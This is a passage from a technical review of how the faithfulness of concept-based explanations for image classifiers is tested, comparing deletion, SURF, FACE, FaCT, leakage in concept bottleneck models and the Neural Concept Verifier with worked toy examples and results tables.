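A deeper problem affects both. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the accuracy term for the simplest case, a concept c and a prediction h that each take the values +1 and −1, with h taken as the label to recover:

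accuracy = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · Pr(c = ℓ)

The sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept, and E[h | c = ℓ] is the average prediction among images with that value. The sum depends only on the statistical association between concept and prediction. Suppose half the images given to an albatross detector show the sea. If the detector predicts "albatross" for 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the two averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9, whether or not the sea affects the detector's predictions.

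As with PACE's score, concepts that merely encode the label would pass. For the zebra-and-horse classifier, these could be Z, which is 1 whenever the classifier predicts zebra, and H, which is 1 whenever it predicts horse. Clustering whole images with one cluster per class could produce very similar concepts.

Prediction tests also don't use the importances. In the toy classifier, the importances of stripes and mane are 4 and 1 for zebra, and 0 and 3 for horse. An explanation that swapped the two values in each class would wrongly attribute the zebra classification mainly to the mane. It would still get the same score as the correct explanation, because the regression only receives the activations (0.8, 0.4, 0.1).

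### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests depend on the importances, which determine which concept is removed first. In the toy classifier, setting stripes to zero turns the zebra's embedding into (0, 0.4, 0.1). The zebra logit falls from 3.7 to 0.5 while the horse logit stays at 1.3, so the prediction changes to horse. Removing the mane instead gives logits of 3.3 and 0.1, which makes zebra more probable. Removing the grass lowers both logits by 0.1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. An insertion test adds concepts to an empty embedding, where stripes alone give logits of 3.2 and 0, or a 96% probability of zebra.

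With the swapped importances, a deletion test would remove the mane first and the prediction would stay at zebra, so the score would correctly get worse. The main advantage of deletion, though, is that it changes the embedding and observes the effect on the prediction. If the sea merely appears alongside albatrosses without influencing the classifier, removing it from the embedding doesn't change the prediction, however well "sea" predicts "albatross".

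Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 1,000 ImageNet validation images from 100 classes by removing and adding image segments. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding only those five to an empty image restored accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network correctly classified more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the classes, including zebra, for which a patch of skin was apparently enough without the whole animal.

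*CRAFT* (2022) deletes concepts instead of parts of the image. It sets a concept's activation to zero, rebuilds the embedding and measures the change in the class's logit. It ranks concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept. On more than 100,000 images, this ranking gave better deletion and insertion curves than the alternative.

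Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) lets a concept be a subspace spanned by several directions, and puts everything its concepts don't cover into a residual subspace. With a linear head, the contributions of the concepts and the residual add up exactly to the logit. This property is also called completeness, but it differs from the completeness that Yeh and colleagues measure. It holds for any choice of concepts, so the informative number is the size of the residual's contribution. If the only concept in the toy dictionary were grass, the zebra logit would still split into 0.1 for grass and 3.6 for the residual.

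*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, HU-MCD, that uses a segmentation model to find candidate concepts with clean outlines. To delete a region, ACE fills it with a constant colour, but many such colours are not neutral to a network, and software that paints in a plausible replacement may restore what was meant to be hidden. HU-MCD instead passes a mask through the network along with the image, so that later layers discard values that depend only on masked regions. The first layer still receives the whole image, because otherwise the padding around a small segment could wipe out its shape.

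Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD, MCD and ACE on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. HU-MCD had the best deletion and insertion curves, although it nearly tied with MCD in places on insertion. ACE did little better than chance on insertion. Each method used its own masking method, so the curves reflect the masking as well as the choice of concepts.

### The objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion altogether, partly because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A value of zero may not mean that the concept is absent, and removing one concept can disturb another. If a plain brown coat gave a stripes value of 0.2 in the toy network, for example, setting stripes to zero would describe an animal less striped than any real one.

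The other reason is that the altered image or embedding may be unlike anything in the data, and a non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. In work on heatmaps, researchers exploited this by altering a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations hid its dependence on features it used for realistic ones.

The second objection is strong against ACE, MCD and HU-MCD, which all delete pixels and then run the whole network. It is much weaker against deletion in the last embedding before a linear head, because removing a concept there subtracts exactly that concept's contribution from each logit, whether or not the resulting embedding is realistic. This is also the only layer at which Kumar and Ahuja's own test works. The question of what "absent" means remains at every layer.

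Deletion also fails to test the magnitudes of the importances. It uses them only to set the order in which concepts are removed, so an explanation that listed 1.1, 1 and 1 for zebra instead of 4, 1 and 1 would produce the same deletion curve. The curve also depends on how a method divides the embedding into concepts. If a dictionary put nearly the whole embedding into one concept, deleting that concept would immediately ruin the prediction and give an excellent score, even if the concept were an unreadable mixture of stripes, mane and grass.

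### Putting the classifier into the factorisation

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, brings the head into NMF by adding a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises. With A for the embeddings, Z for the activations and D for the dictionary, as before, the new quantity is

½‖A − ZDᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the classifier's probabilities for the original embeddings and q is its probabilities for the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p and is zero when they are equal. λ sets the weight given to this divergence.

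The second term distinguishes between errors that the first penalizes equally. In the toy zebra, lowering the stripes coordinate by 0.1 reduces the probability of zebra from 92% to 88%, a KL divergence of about 0.007, while the same error in grass gives a divergence of zero. FACE's objective therefore prioritizes accuracy in stripes over accuracy in grass. FACE can no longer use NMF's standard updates, so it updates Z and D in turn by gradient descent and sets any negative entries to zero.

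Bhusal and colleagues first tested whether correctly classified images kept their label after each method reconstructed their embeddings. With CRAFT, only 40% of the "train" images did, whereas with FACE every image did in every class shown. They then compared the methods using 25 concepts per class. The table shows the results for their ResNet-34 network. C-Del is the area above the accuracy curve as concepts are deleted, and C-Ins reflects how quickly accuracy recovers as concepts are inserted.

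| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | C-Ins (higher is better) | C-Del (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
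| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE has the lowest KL divergence and the highest C-Ins and C-Del throughout, and the same holds on a second network, MobileNetV2. ICE has the lowest reconstruction error in every row group and the lowest C-Del, which supports the claim that low reconstruction error does not reliably indicate faithfulness.

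The KL results are weaker evidence than they appear, because FACE directly minimises KL divergence. C-Del is a more independent check, but it doesn't follow KL divergence closely. On ImageNet, FACE's divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's (0.220 against 0.240), yet its C-Del is far higher. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, FACE's divergence is five times lower than CRAFT's, but their C-Del scores are nearly the same. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to the dataset having only four classes. Much of FACE's gain on deletion may also come from concentrating importance in fewer concepts, which they also report and which by itself steepens a deletion curve.

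FACE has a guarantee from Pinsker's inequality: the absolute differences between p and q, summed over the classes, cannot exceed √(2 · KL). The ImageNet KL of 0.220 still allows up to a third of the probability, on average, to be assigned to the wrong classes, while CelebA's 0.021 allows up to about a tenth.

The effect of raising λ depends on the dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ of 10⁻⁵ improved both C-Ins and C-Del, but values of 1,000 or more made them much worse. On CelebA, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000. Anyone using FACE on new data would have to search for a suitable value.

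### Adding up the explanation: ICE and SURF

A KL divergence between the original and rebuilt predictions tests the activations and the dictionary, but not the importances. The same is true of the older test that Zhang and colleagues designed for ICE. They rebuild the embedding from the activations, run the classifier's head on it, and report how often the predicted class stays the same and the total absolute error in the logit as a fraction of the total logit. They compute this error only for each image's true class.

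They defend an imperfect score by suggesting that, if an explanation must be exactly right, one can discard the original final layers and use the approximation as the classifier. The explanation then describes the new model perfectly. With 30 or more concepts, this change lowered accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF.

In the toy example, ICE's test rebuilds (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) exactly and gets logits of 3.7 and 1.3, so the explanation with stripes and mane swapped again gets a perfect score. In their 2026 paper at the CVPR computer vision conference, Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF (surrogate faithfulness), a test that would catch the swap. They argue that the surrogate should be simple and use every part of the explanation, and that its metric should cover all classes, not only the predicted or true one.

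SURF's surrogate is the multiply-and-add rule:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · aᵢₖ

where aᵢₖ is the activation of concept k in the dictionary for class i, and αᵢₖ is its stated importance. It has nothing to train. SURF then reports two errors:

logit error = average over images and classes of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = average over images of ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Here y and p are the classifier's logits and probabilities, and ŷ and p̂ are the surrogate's. The probability error ranges from 0 to 1 and can be read as the share of probability on the wrong classes.

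For the swapped explanation, the zebra logit is 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5 and the horse logit is 3 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5. Both are off by 1.2, so the logit error is 1.2. The surrogate gives each animal a probability of 50%, whereas the classifier gave zebra 91.7%, so the probability error is 0.417.

Kumar and Ahuja report the errors in both logits and probabilities because either measure can be misleading on its own. If an explanation gave grass an importance of 5 instead of 1 in both classes, both logits would rise by 0.4, but the probabilities would still be exactly right. The probabilities can also look accurate when the surrogate gets the winning class right but the logits of the other classes badly wrong.

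SURF is similar to ICE's test. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that, with a linear head, running the head on the rebuilt embedding is the same as multiplying each activation by its importance and summing the results, provided the importance is the product of the concept direction and the head's weights. The two tests differ when a method defines importance another way, or when the evaluation includes classes other than the true one.

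### The randomisation check

No list of correct explanations exists for checking a test of faithfulness, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose order of merit they knew in advance. They did this for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation copies the head by giving each class one concept, which points along the head's weight vector for that class and takes the vector's length as its importance. A second version keeps these directions but draws the importances at random, and a third draws the directions at random too. A sound test should score each version worse than the one before.

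| Test | Explanation | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (trained network) | perfect | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Completeness (trained network) | random importances | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Completeness (trained network) | all random | 97.6% | 0.125 |
| ICE's reconstruction | perfect | 100% | 0.000 |
| ICE's reconstruction | random importances | 100% | 0.000 |
| ICE's reconstruction | all random | 3.3% | 0.882 |
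| SURF | perfect | 100% | 0.000 |
| SURF | random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| SURF | all random | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF behaves as required. ICE's test can't tell random importances from correct ones, and the completeness test prefers random concepts to perfect ones.

In the perfect case, each concept's activation already determines its class's logit, so a function g that solves the problem exactly should exist. The completeness score of 9% must therefore mean that training failed to find it. Kumar and Ahuja's version also computes each class's logit from that class's concept alone, whereas Yeh and colleagues feed g all the concepts together, so the 9% is weak evidence about completeness as Yeh and colleagues define it. The 97.6% is more damaging to prediction tests, because it means that a trained network can recover the class from meaningless directions.

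SURF also had an advantage in this check because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it tests, so a copy of that layer is bound to score perfectly. A "perfect" explanation with one concept per class explains little, since the concept for zebra is just whatever raises the zebra logit. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF measures only faithfulness and should be paired with a study of whether people understand the concepts.

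### Seven methods on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same network, allowing each five concepts per class. One of these, CDISCO, finds directions using a method related to PCA and scores them using gradients. Another, C-SHAP, is the method of Yeh and colleagues.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
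| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

The last column compares the surrogate's ranking of all 101 classes with the classifier's, and a value of 1 is a perfect match. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, including the SAE, whose surrogate still puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

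They offer two explanations. Most of the methods learn a separate dictionary for each class from that class's images, which fits images of other classes poorly. Most are also not designed to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can reproduce them only by including a residual that cannot be shown to a reader, so Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero for MCD and HU-MCD.

The results look much worse in some columns than in others. Four of the seven methods are nearly perfect on the top class. That might be enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts favoured "zebra", but explaining why the classifier chose zebra over horse also requires the horse logit. The rank correlations may understate how well the methods do. Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with label smoothing, which pushes the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards the same small value, so the order of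 the bottom ninety or so classes may mean very little.

CRAFT gives the right class on 90.6% of images, but its probability error is 0.878, almost the same as the 0.883 for random explanations. A likely reason is the scale of its importances. These are Sobol indices, shares of variation that lie between 0 and 1, and they were not designed to be multiplied by activations and added up to a logit. In the toy example, dividing every importance by ten gives logits of 0.37 and 0.13. Zebra still comes first, but its probability falls from 92% to 56%, an error of 0.36. With 101 classes, shrinking the logits makes the probabilities almost equal.

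For MCD and HU-MCD, however, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the product of direction and head weights, which is the form that scores well under SURF. So the benchmark doesn't show whether CRAFT scores poorly because of its concepts or only because of the importances assigned to them. Scoring CRAFT again with the same kind of importances would separate the two. CRAFT's readers do see the Sobol indices, so it seems fair to count it as a defect in the explanation that they can't use those numbers to reach the prediction. But this is a much smaller defect than having the wrong concepts, and multiplying the indices by a constant might repair part of it.

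The SAE's lead is also partly due to the set-up. The SAE learned one dictionary of 505 concepts for all 101 classes and could use any concept for any image. CRAFT also had 505 concepts in total, but only five per class, and had to compute each class's logit from that class's five concepts.

The ranking varied on other tasks. The SAE had the lowest errors on two more networks trained on the same objects, but on one of them, VGG11, its probability error was 0.567 and its top class was right only 62.4% of the time, against 93.7% for ICE. On a network that recognises facial attributes, such as hair colour, MCD did best, matching the network on 96.6% of attributes, compared with 81.9% for the SAE and 19.6% for CRAFT, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. On a vision transformer that estimates age from a photograph, the SAE's surrogate was off by an average of 3.67 years and CDISCO's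 by 32.6. ICE and CRAFT couldn't be used on this network because NMF requires non-negative embeddings.

SURF applies only to a final linear layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. With a non-linear head, no fixed set of importances would reproduce the logits, so even a very good explanation would score badly. SURF therefore tests explanations of the simplest step in the network and leaves out how the encoder came to detect stripes.

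The seven methods did not include PACE or FACE. PACE would be easy to add, because SURF could use its concept shares and its label model's weights directly, without fitting anything. If training kept the weights between −1 and 1, as the proof of PACE's theorem assumes, the surrogate would give every class nearly the same probability, and PACE would do about as badly as CRAFT.

*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), whose measurement points in the opposite direction from SURF's, replaces NMF with a non-linear network and scores explanations by "Faith", the average of fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is based on ICE's relative error. Coherence, a measure from signal processing, treats the outputs of the classifier and the explainer as two signals and measures how closely they vary together at each frequency. *TraNCE* includes coherence on the grounds that readers can accept a slightly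 inaccurate explanation if it is consistently so.

On a ResNet-50 and pictures of Australian kelpie dogs, CRAFT scored 98.7% for Faith and TraNCE 98.9%. ACE, the weakest of the concept methods, still scored 95.0%. Coherence was at least 98.8% for all of them, so averaging it with fidelity mostly hides the differences in fidelity, which was 91.1% for ACE and 97.9% for TraNCE. Coherence also stays at its maximum if the explainer halves every output, an error that SURF would penalise heavily. Akpudo and colleagues would call CRAFT almost perfectly faithful, whereas Kumar and Ahuja rate it close to random. The datasets differ, but most of the gap is probably because Faith ignores the stated concept importances and SURF depends on them.

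### What would decide between the tests

SURF also misses one kind of error, which deletion can detect. Suppose the toy embedding has a fourth coordinate, w for savanna, which the head ignores but which happens to equal the stripes value in every test picture. An explanation that named savanna instead of stripes, with an importance of 4 for zebra and 0 for horse, would reproduce every logit exactly, so both of SURF's errors would be zero. Setting w to zero would reveal the mistake, because the logits would stay at 3.7 and 1.3.

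SURF does better with the label-encoding concepts Z and H. Giving Z an importance of 2.4 for zebra reproduces the classifier's 92% for the original picture. For a zebra with fainter stripes, at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the classifier gives 77%, but the surrogate still gives 92%. The table shows the outcome for each fault in the toy classifier, with deletion applied to the embedding.

| Fault in the explanation | Worse score for prediction? | For deletion? | For ICE's reconstruction? | For SURF? |
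|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane importances swapped | no | yes | no | yes |
| All importances divided by ten | no | no | no | yes |
| Concepts that only encode the label | no | no | only in the logit error | yes |
| Savanna named in place of stripes | no | yes | yes | no |

No single test detects all four faults, but deletion and SURF together do. This is a reason to report both, at least for a final linear layer, where unrealistic embeddings matter least. A good prediction score alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

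A toy example can't show which faults are common in real explanations, and the randomisation check only covers explanations that are entirely random. A better experiment would use computer-rendered scenes, where a zebra's stripes can be removed before the image is made, instead of blanking out pixels or coordinates afterwards. The classifier would be trained on scenes where the background varies independently of the animal, so that the background doesn't help predict the animal, and then explained on scenes where zebras and savanna always appear together. Each explanation implies how much every logit should change when the stripes or the savanna are removed, and re-rendering the scene shows how much it actually changes. The best test of faithfulness is the one whose scores, computed without the re-rendered scenes, best predict which explanations get those changes right.

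In 2019, Yeh and colleagues used a synthetic dataset whose true concepts they knew to compare methods of finding concepts, but they did not use it to compare tests of faithfulness. If the rendered scenes showed that explanations often include concepts that merely co-occur with the true ones, such as savanna, deletion would deserve more weight than Kumar and Ahuja give it. If the most common fault were giving concepts the wrong amount of importance, that would favour SURF.

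## Faithfulness built into the model

Deletion and SURF both compare an explanation with a classifier that doesn't use the explanation to make predictions. That comparison is unnecessary for a model built to predict through its concepts, because the explanation records a step in the model's computation.

### Self-explaining networks and concept bottlenecks

The self-explaining network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 computes a class score as

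f(x) = Σₖ θₖ(x) · hₖ(x)

where hₖ(x) is the value of concept k in the input x and θₖ(x) is its weight. The toy classifier has this form, with fixed weights of 4, 1 and 1 for zebra. A self-explaining network instead computes new weights for each input, so stripes can count for more on an animal than on a deckchair. The reader sees the values and the weights, and their products add up to the score exactly.

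An exact sum alone is a weak requirement. A network with one concept fixed at 1 and a weight that always equals the zebra logit also satisfies the formula, but it explains nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore train the weights to change little between inputs with similar concept values, so that the model behaves almost linearly around each input.

In concept bottleneck models, which took their present form in 2020, the encoder predicts concepts that people have labelled, and the head predicts the class from those predictions alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train them. One can train the encoder and head independently, with the head learning from the true concept labels; sequentially, with the head learning from the trained encoder's predictions; or jointly, minimising the class error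 plus λ times the concept error. At λ = 0, the jointly trained model is an ordinary network.

A bottleneck is attractive because people can correct it. If the encoder misses the stripes on a muddy zebra, someone can set "stripes" to 1 and the head will compute a new prediction.

### How FaCT works

Labelling concepts is expensive, and the labels may not match what a network finds useful. *FaCT* keeps the idea of predicting through concepts but lets a sparse autoencoder find them. Four steps lead from a class score back to the pixels:

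1. The network consists of B-cos layers. These have no added constants, and every weight vector w has length 1. The output is (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1), where the cosine measures how well the input x lines up with w. Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, so for that input the layer is a plain matrix multiplication. A stack of such layers is then also a single matrix.
2. At a chosen layer, an SAE rebuilds each patch's embedding from a few concepts, usually 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. Later layers receive only the rebuilt embedding, so whatever the SAE failed to capture cannot affect the prediction.
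3. Because the later layers reduce to one matrix, each logit is a sum of concept contributions. A contribution is the concept's activation times its effective weight, added up over the patches. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.
4. The earlier layers also reduce to one matrix, so each concept's activation is a sum of pixel contributions. This gives a heatmap of the concept at full resolution, whereas CRAFT enlarges a coarse map of activations.

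The SAE has no added constants either, since a constant would raise or lower logits without belonging to any concept.

FaCT uses one concept dictionary for all classes, which helps trace mistakes. When it misclassified a basketball image as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. CRAFT found a "floor" concept for each of the two classes, but the concepts were not connected because each class had its own dictionary.

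### Accuracy, consistency and user ratings

Adding the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in every configuration that *FaCT* selected, compared with the same B-cos network without it. On photographs of birds, the loss was under 1%. The SAE added less than 0.2 milliseconds of computing time per image. Because the baseline already uses B-cos layers, the accuracy figures exclude any loss from choosing those layers.

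*FaCT* also introduces the C² score, which measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, supplies a feature vector for every pixel. The score averages these vectors, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more to the concept. It then compares the averages for pairs of images by cosine similarity, with images with high activations counting more. Finally, it subtracts the similarity that random heatmaps would give. Without this subtraction, any method with separate concepts for each class would look consistent, because random heatmaps scored about 0.40 when all the images came from one class and almost zero across all of ImageNet.

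The comparison below is with "channels", the individual coordinates of the B-cos network's own embedding.

| Network and data | Layer | C² of channels | C² of FaCT's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | last block | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | third of four blocks | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, birds | third of four blocks | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, birds | last block | 0.32 | 0.58 |

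In a user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated each concept most strongly and rated the concept's interpretability from 1 to 5. They rated the 200 sampled FaCT concepts much higher than the 60 sampled channels. The C² ranking of the late-layer concepts correlated with every volunteer's ratings, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

Adding heatmaps to the images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The detailed comparison covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Part of the rise in that comparison could be regression to the mean, because concepts chosen for low initial ratings tend to be rated higher by a second group of raters, even without heatmaps.

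### What an exact sum leaves open

The first objection to this approach is that the explanation is faithful to the new model, not to the one it replaces. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to deploy FaCT, but it is decisive for someone auditing a classifier already in use. FaCT keeps the trained B-cos weights and adds only the SAE, so it stays closer to its original than a model trained from scratch would. But with a 3% loss of accuracy, the two models could still disagree on more than 3% of images, and they could reach the same prediction in different ways.

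A less obvious problem is that a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 points along stripes and receives an input with 0.3 of stripes and 0.4 of grass. The input has length 0.5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. In the exact sum, stripes contribute all 0.18 and grass contributes nothing. Without grass, the cosine would be 1 and the output 0.3. Grass therefore lowered the output by 0.12, despite its zero contribution, because it reduced the effective weight on stripes. The same can happen in any model whose weights depend on the input, including the self-explaining network.

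Contributions seem to be a good guide to which concepts matter, even though they are not exact effects. When *FaCT* ran deletion tests, the logit and the accuracy fell faster when it removed concepts in order of contribution than when it ordered them by Saliency or by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, though, because the dictionary was so large that *FaCT* used only 4 sampling designs per image instead of CRAFT's 32.

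The deletion tests also found a few concepts in the early layers that were active on every image, and removing them made accuracy collapse. *FaCT* suggests that they represent the average embedding. An exact sum has to include them, but a reader learns little from hearing that a large part of the "zebra" logit came from something present in every photograph. More generally, *FaCT* acknowledges that some of its concepts got low ratings and that nobody knows whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

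### Leakage

A concept bottleneck gives each concept a label from the start, but the number for a concept can also encode information that the label doesn't cover. Because of this problem, known as leakage, labels may not fully avoid the problem of meaningless concepts.

Suppose a model has two concepts, stripes and mane, and should answer yes to "horse family" if either is present. Parisini and colleagues trained bottlenecks on a task of this form. For each concept, the encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as present. Joint training could produce these values for stripes:

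| Stripes present | Mane present | Correct answer | Value of "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the stripes concept is 100% accurate. But the head can now ignore the mane concept and answer yes whenever "stripes" exceeds 0.25. For a plain brown horse, the explanation would give "stripes" a value of 0.4. That value did produce the answer, but it indicates a mane rather than stripes. Correcting it to 0 would change a right answer to a wrong one.

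Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For one concept it is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

where c is the true concept label, ĉ is the model's value for it, y is the class, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. If the four rows above are equally common, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true stripes label removes 0.31 of them and the leaky value removes all 0.81, so CTL is 0.62. A companion score, ICL, measures the extra information that concepts carry about each other.

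Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks that both got every concept and every class right. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have changed nothing. One model was unaffected. The other had been trained with a tenth of the weight on concept accuracy, and its class accuracy fell 67 percentage points below that of a head trained on the true concepts. The causes of leakage they found included too little weight on the concepts, a concept set that lacked something the task needed, and a linear head on a task that was not linear in the concepts.

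A further problem with bottlenecks that take their concepts from a language model or a vision-language model, without hand labelling, is that even random concepts can keep accuracy high. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites earlier findings that this can happen once there are nearly as many concepts as embedding dimensions. In the toy case, three random directions in a three-dimensional embedding give three numbers from which a linear head can recover stripes, mane and grass, whatever the directions are called. The paper gives the example of a model that recognises cats using "body paint" and "doors".

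Recent measurements suggest that newer designs have not solved this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four architectures, with one training run each:

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM), with a vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

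ECBM's near-perfect leakage score is misleading because the model predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept values don't need to carry extra information, and they don't explain the prediction. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the head depends on the concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any class information that still passes through the bottleneck cannot come from their meaning. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, whereas a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly.

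Keeping the number of active concepts small doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) point out that if a bird has, say, 10 of 100 attributes, a model that marks all 100 as absent is still right about 90% of them. They propose checking how many of the concepts a model marks as active are actually present.

### The case for allowing some leakage

A simple way to stop leakage is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. The model's accuracy is then limited by its concept list. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from a bird dataset, the accuracy of a head trained on the true values of the remaining concepts fell from 100% to 84%.

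*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. The leaked information should be kept separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, the paper adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after all the listed concepts have been set to their true values.

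The main test used the bird data with only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a non-leaky one. It predicted the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each class in the two models, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

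This is a good case for the leaky model as a classifier that people can correct, but a less convincing defence of its explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable because nobody has defined the term, but faithfulness is easier to define. Both heads are linear, so one could use SURF to check how much of each logit the 22 concepts account for. The overlap in the top five doesn't show this, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a non-leaky model with the same 22 concepts couldn't explain more. That seems right, provided the reader is told how much is missing.

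### The Neural Concept Verifier

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness through a game between three networks. Merlin selects a small set of concepts from an image to help the classifier, Arthur, find the right class. Morgana selects a set to mislead Arthur. Arthur receives one of the two sets, with no indication of which network selected it, and either predicts a class or abstains.

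completeness = probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's set

soundness = probability that Arthur names the right class or abstains, given Morgana's set

Completeness here has nothing to do with Yeh and colleagues' score of that name, or with contributions adding up to a logit.

Morgana is meant to prevent the cheating that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X, where the choice of pixel encoded the answer. Suppose every picture contains both grass and a mane, and Merlin selects only the grass for zebras and only the mane for horses. Arthur could learn this code, and completeness would be 100%. But Morgana could then select the grass in a picture of a horse, and Arthur would classify it as a zebra. To resist this, Arthur has to stop treating grass as evidence of a zebra, so Merlin has to select stripes instead.

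Turan and colleagues call explanations for a class faithful if the errors in completeness and soundness are both small and some further assumptions hold. Together these imply that Merlin's selection has high precision, meaning that other images with the same values for the selected concepts usually belong to the same class. For two equally common classes, with error rates ε_c for completeness and ε_s for soundness, the bound is

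precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s)

where r = κ/α. The first unknown, κ, is large when concepts that are spread over many images of one class are packed into a few images of the other. Morgana can then fool Arthur only on those few images, and soundness looks high even though the concepts are uninformative. The second, α, compares Morgana's skill at finding misleading sets with Merlin's skill at finding helpful ones.

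The bound depends heavily on these unknowns. With ε_c = 5% and ε_s = 1%, it guarantees a precision of 94% if r = 1, 70% if r = 32, and only 18% if r = 320, which is worse than guessing. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that neither κ nor α can generally be estimated from data. They cite Merlin and Morgana's shared architecture as a reason to think that α is close to 1. Precision can't be measured directly on photographs either, because the concept values used there are continuous and two images almost never share exactly the same ones. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and report only completeness and soundness.

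| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
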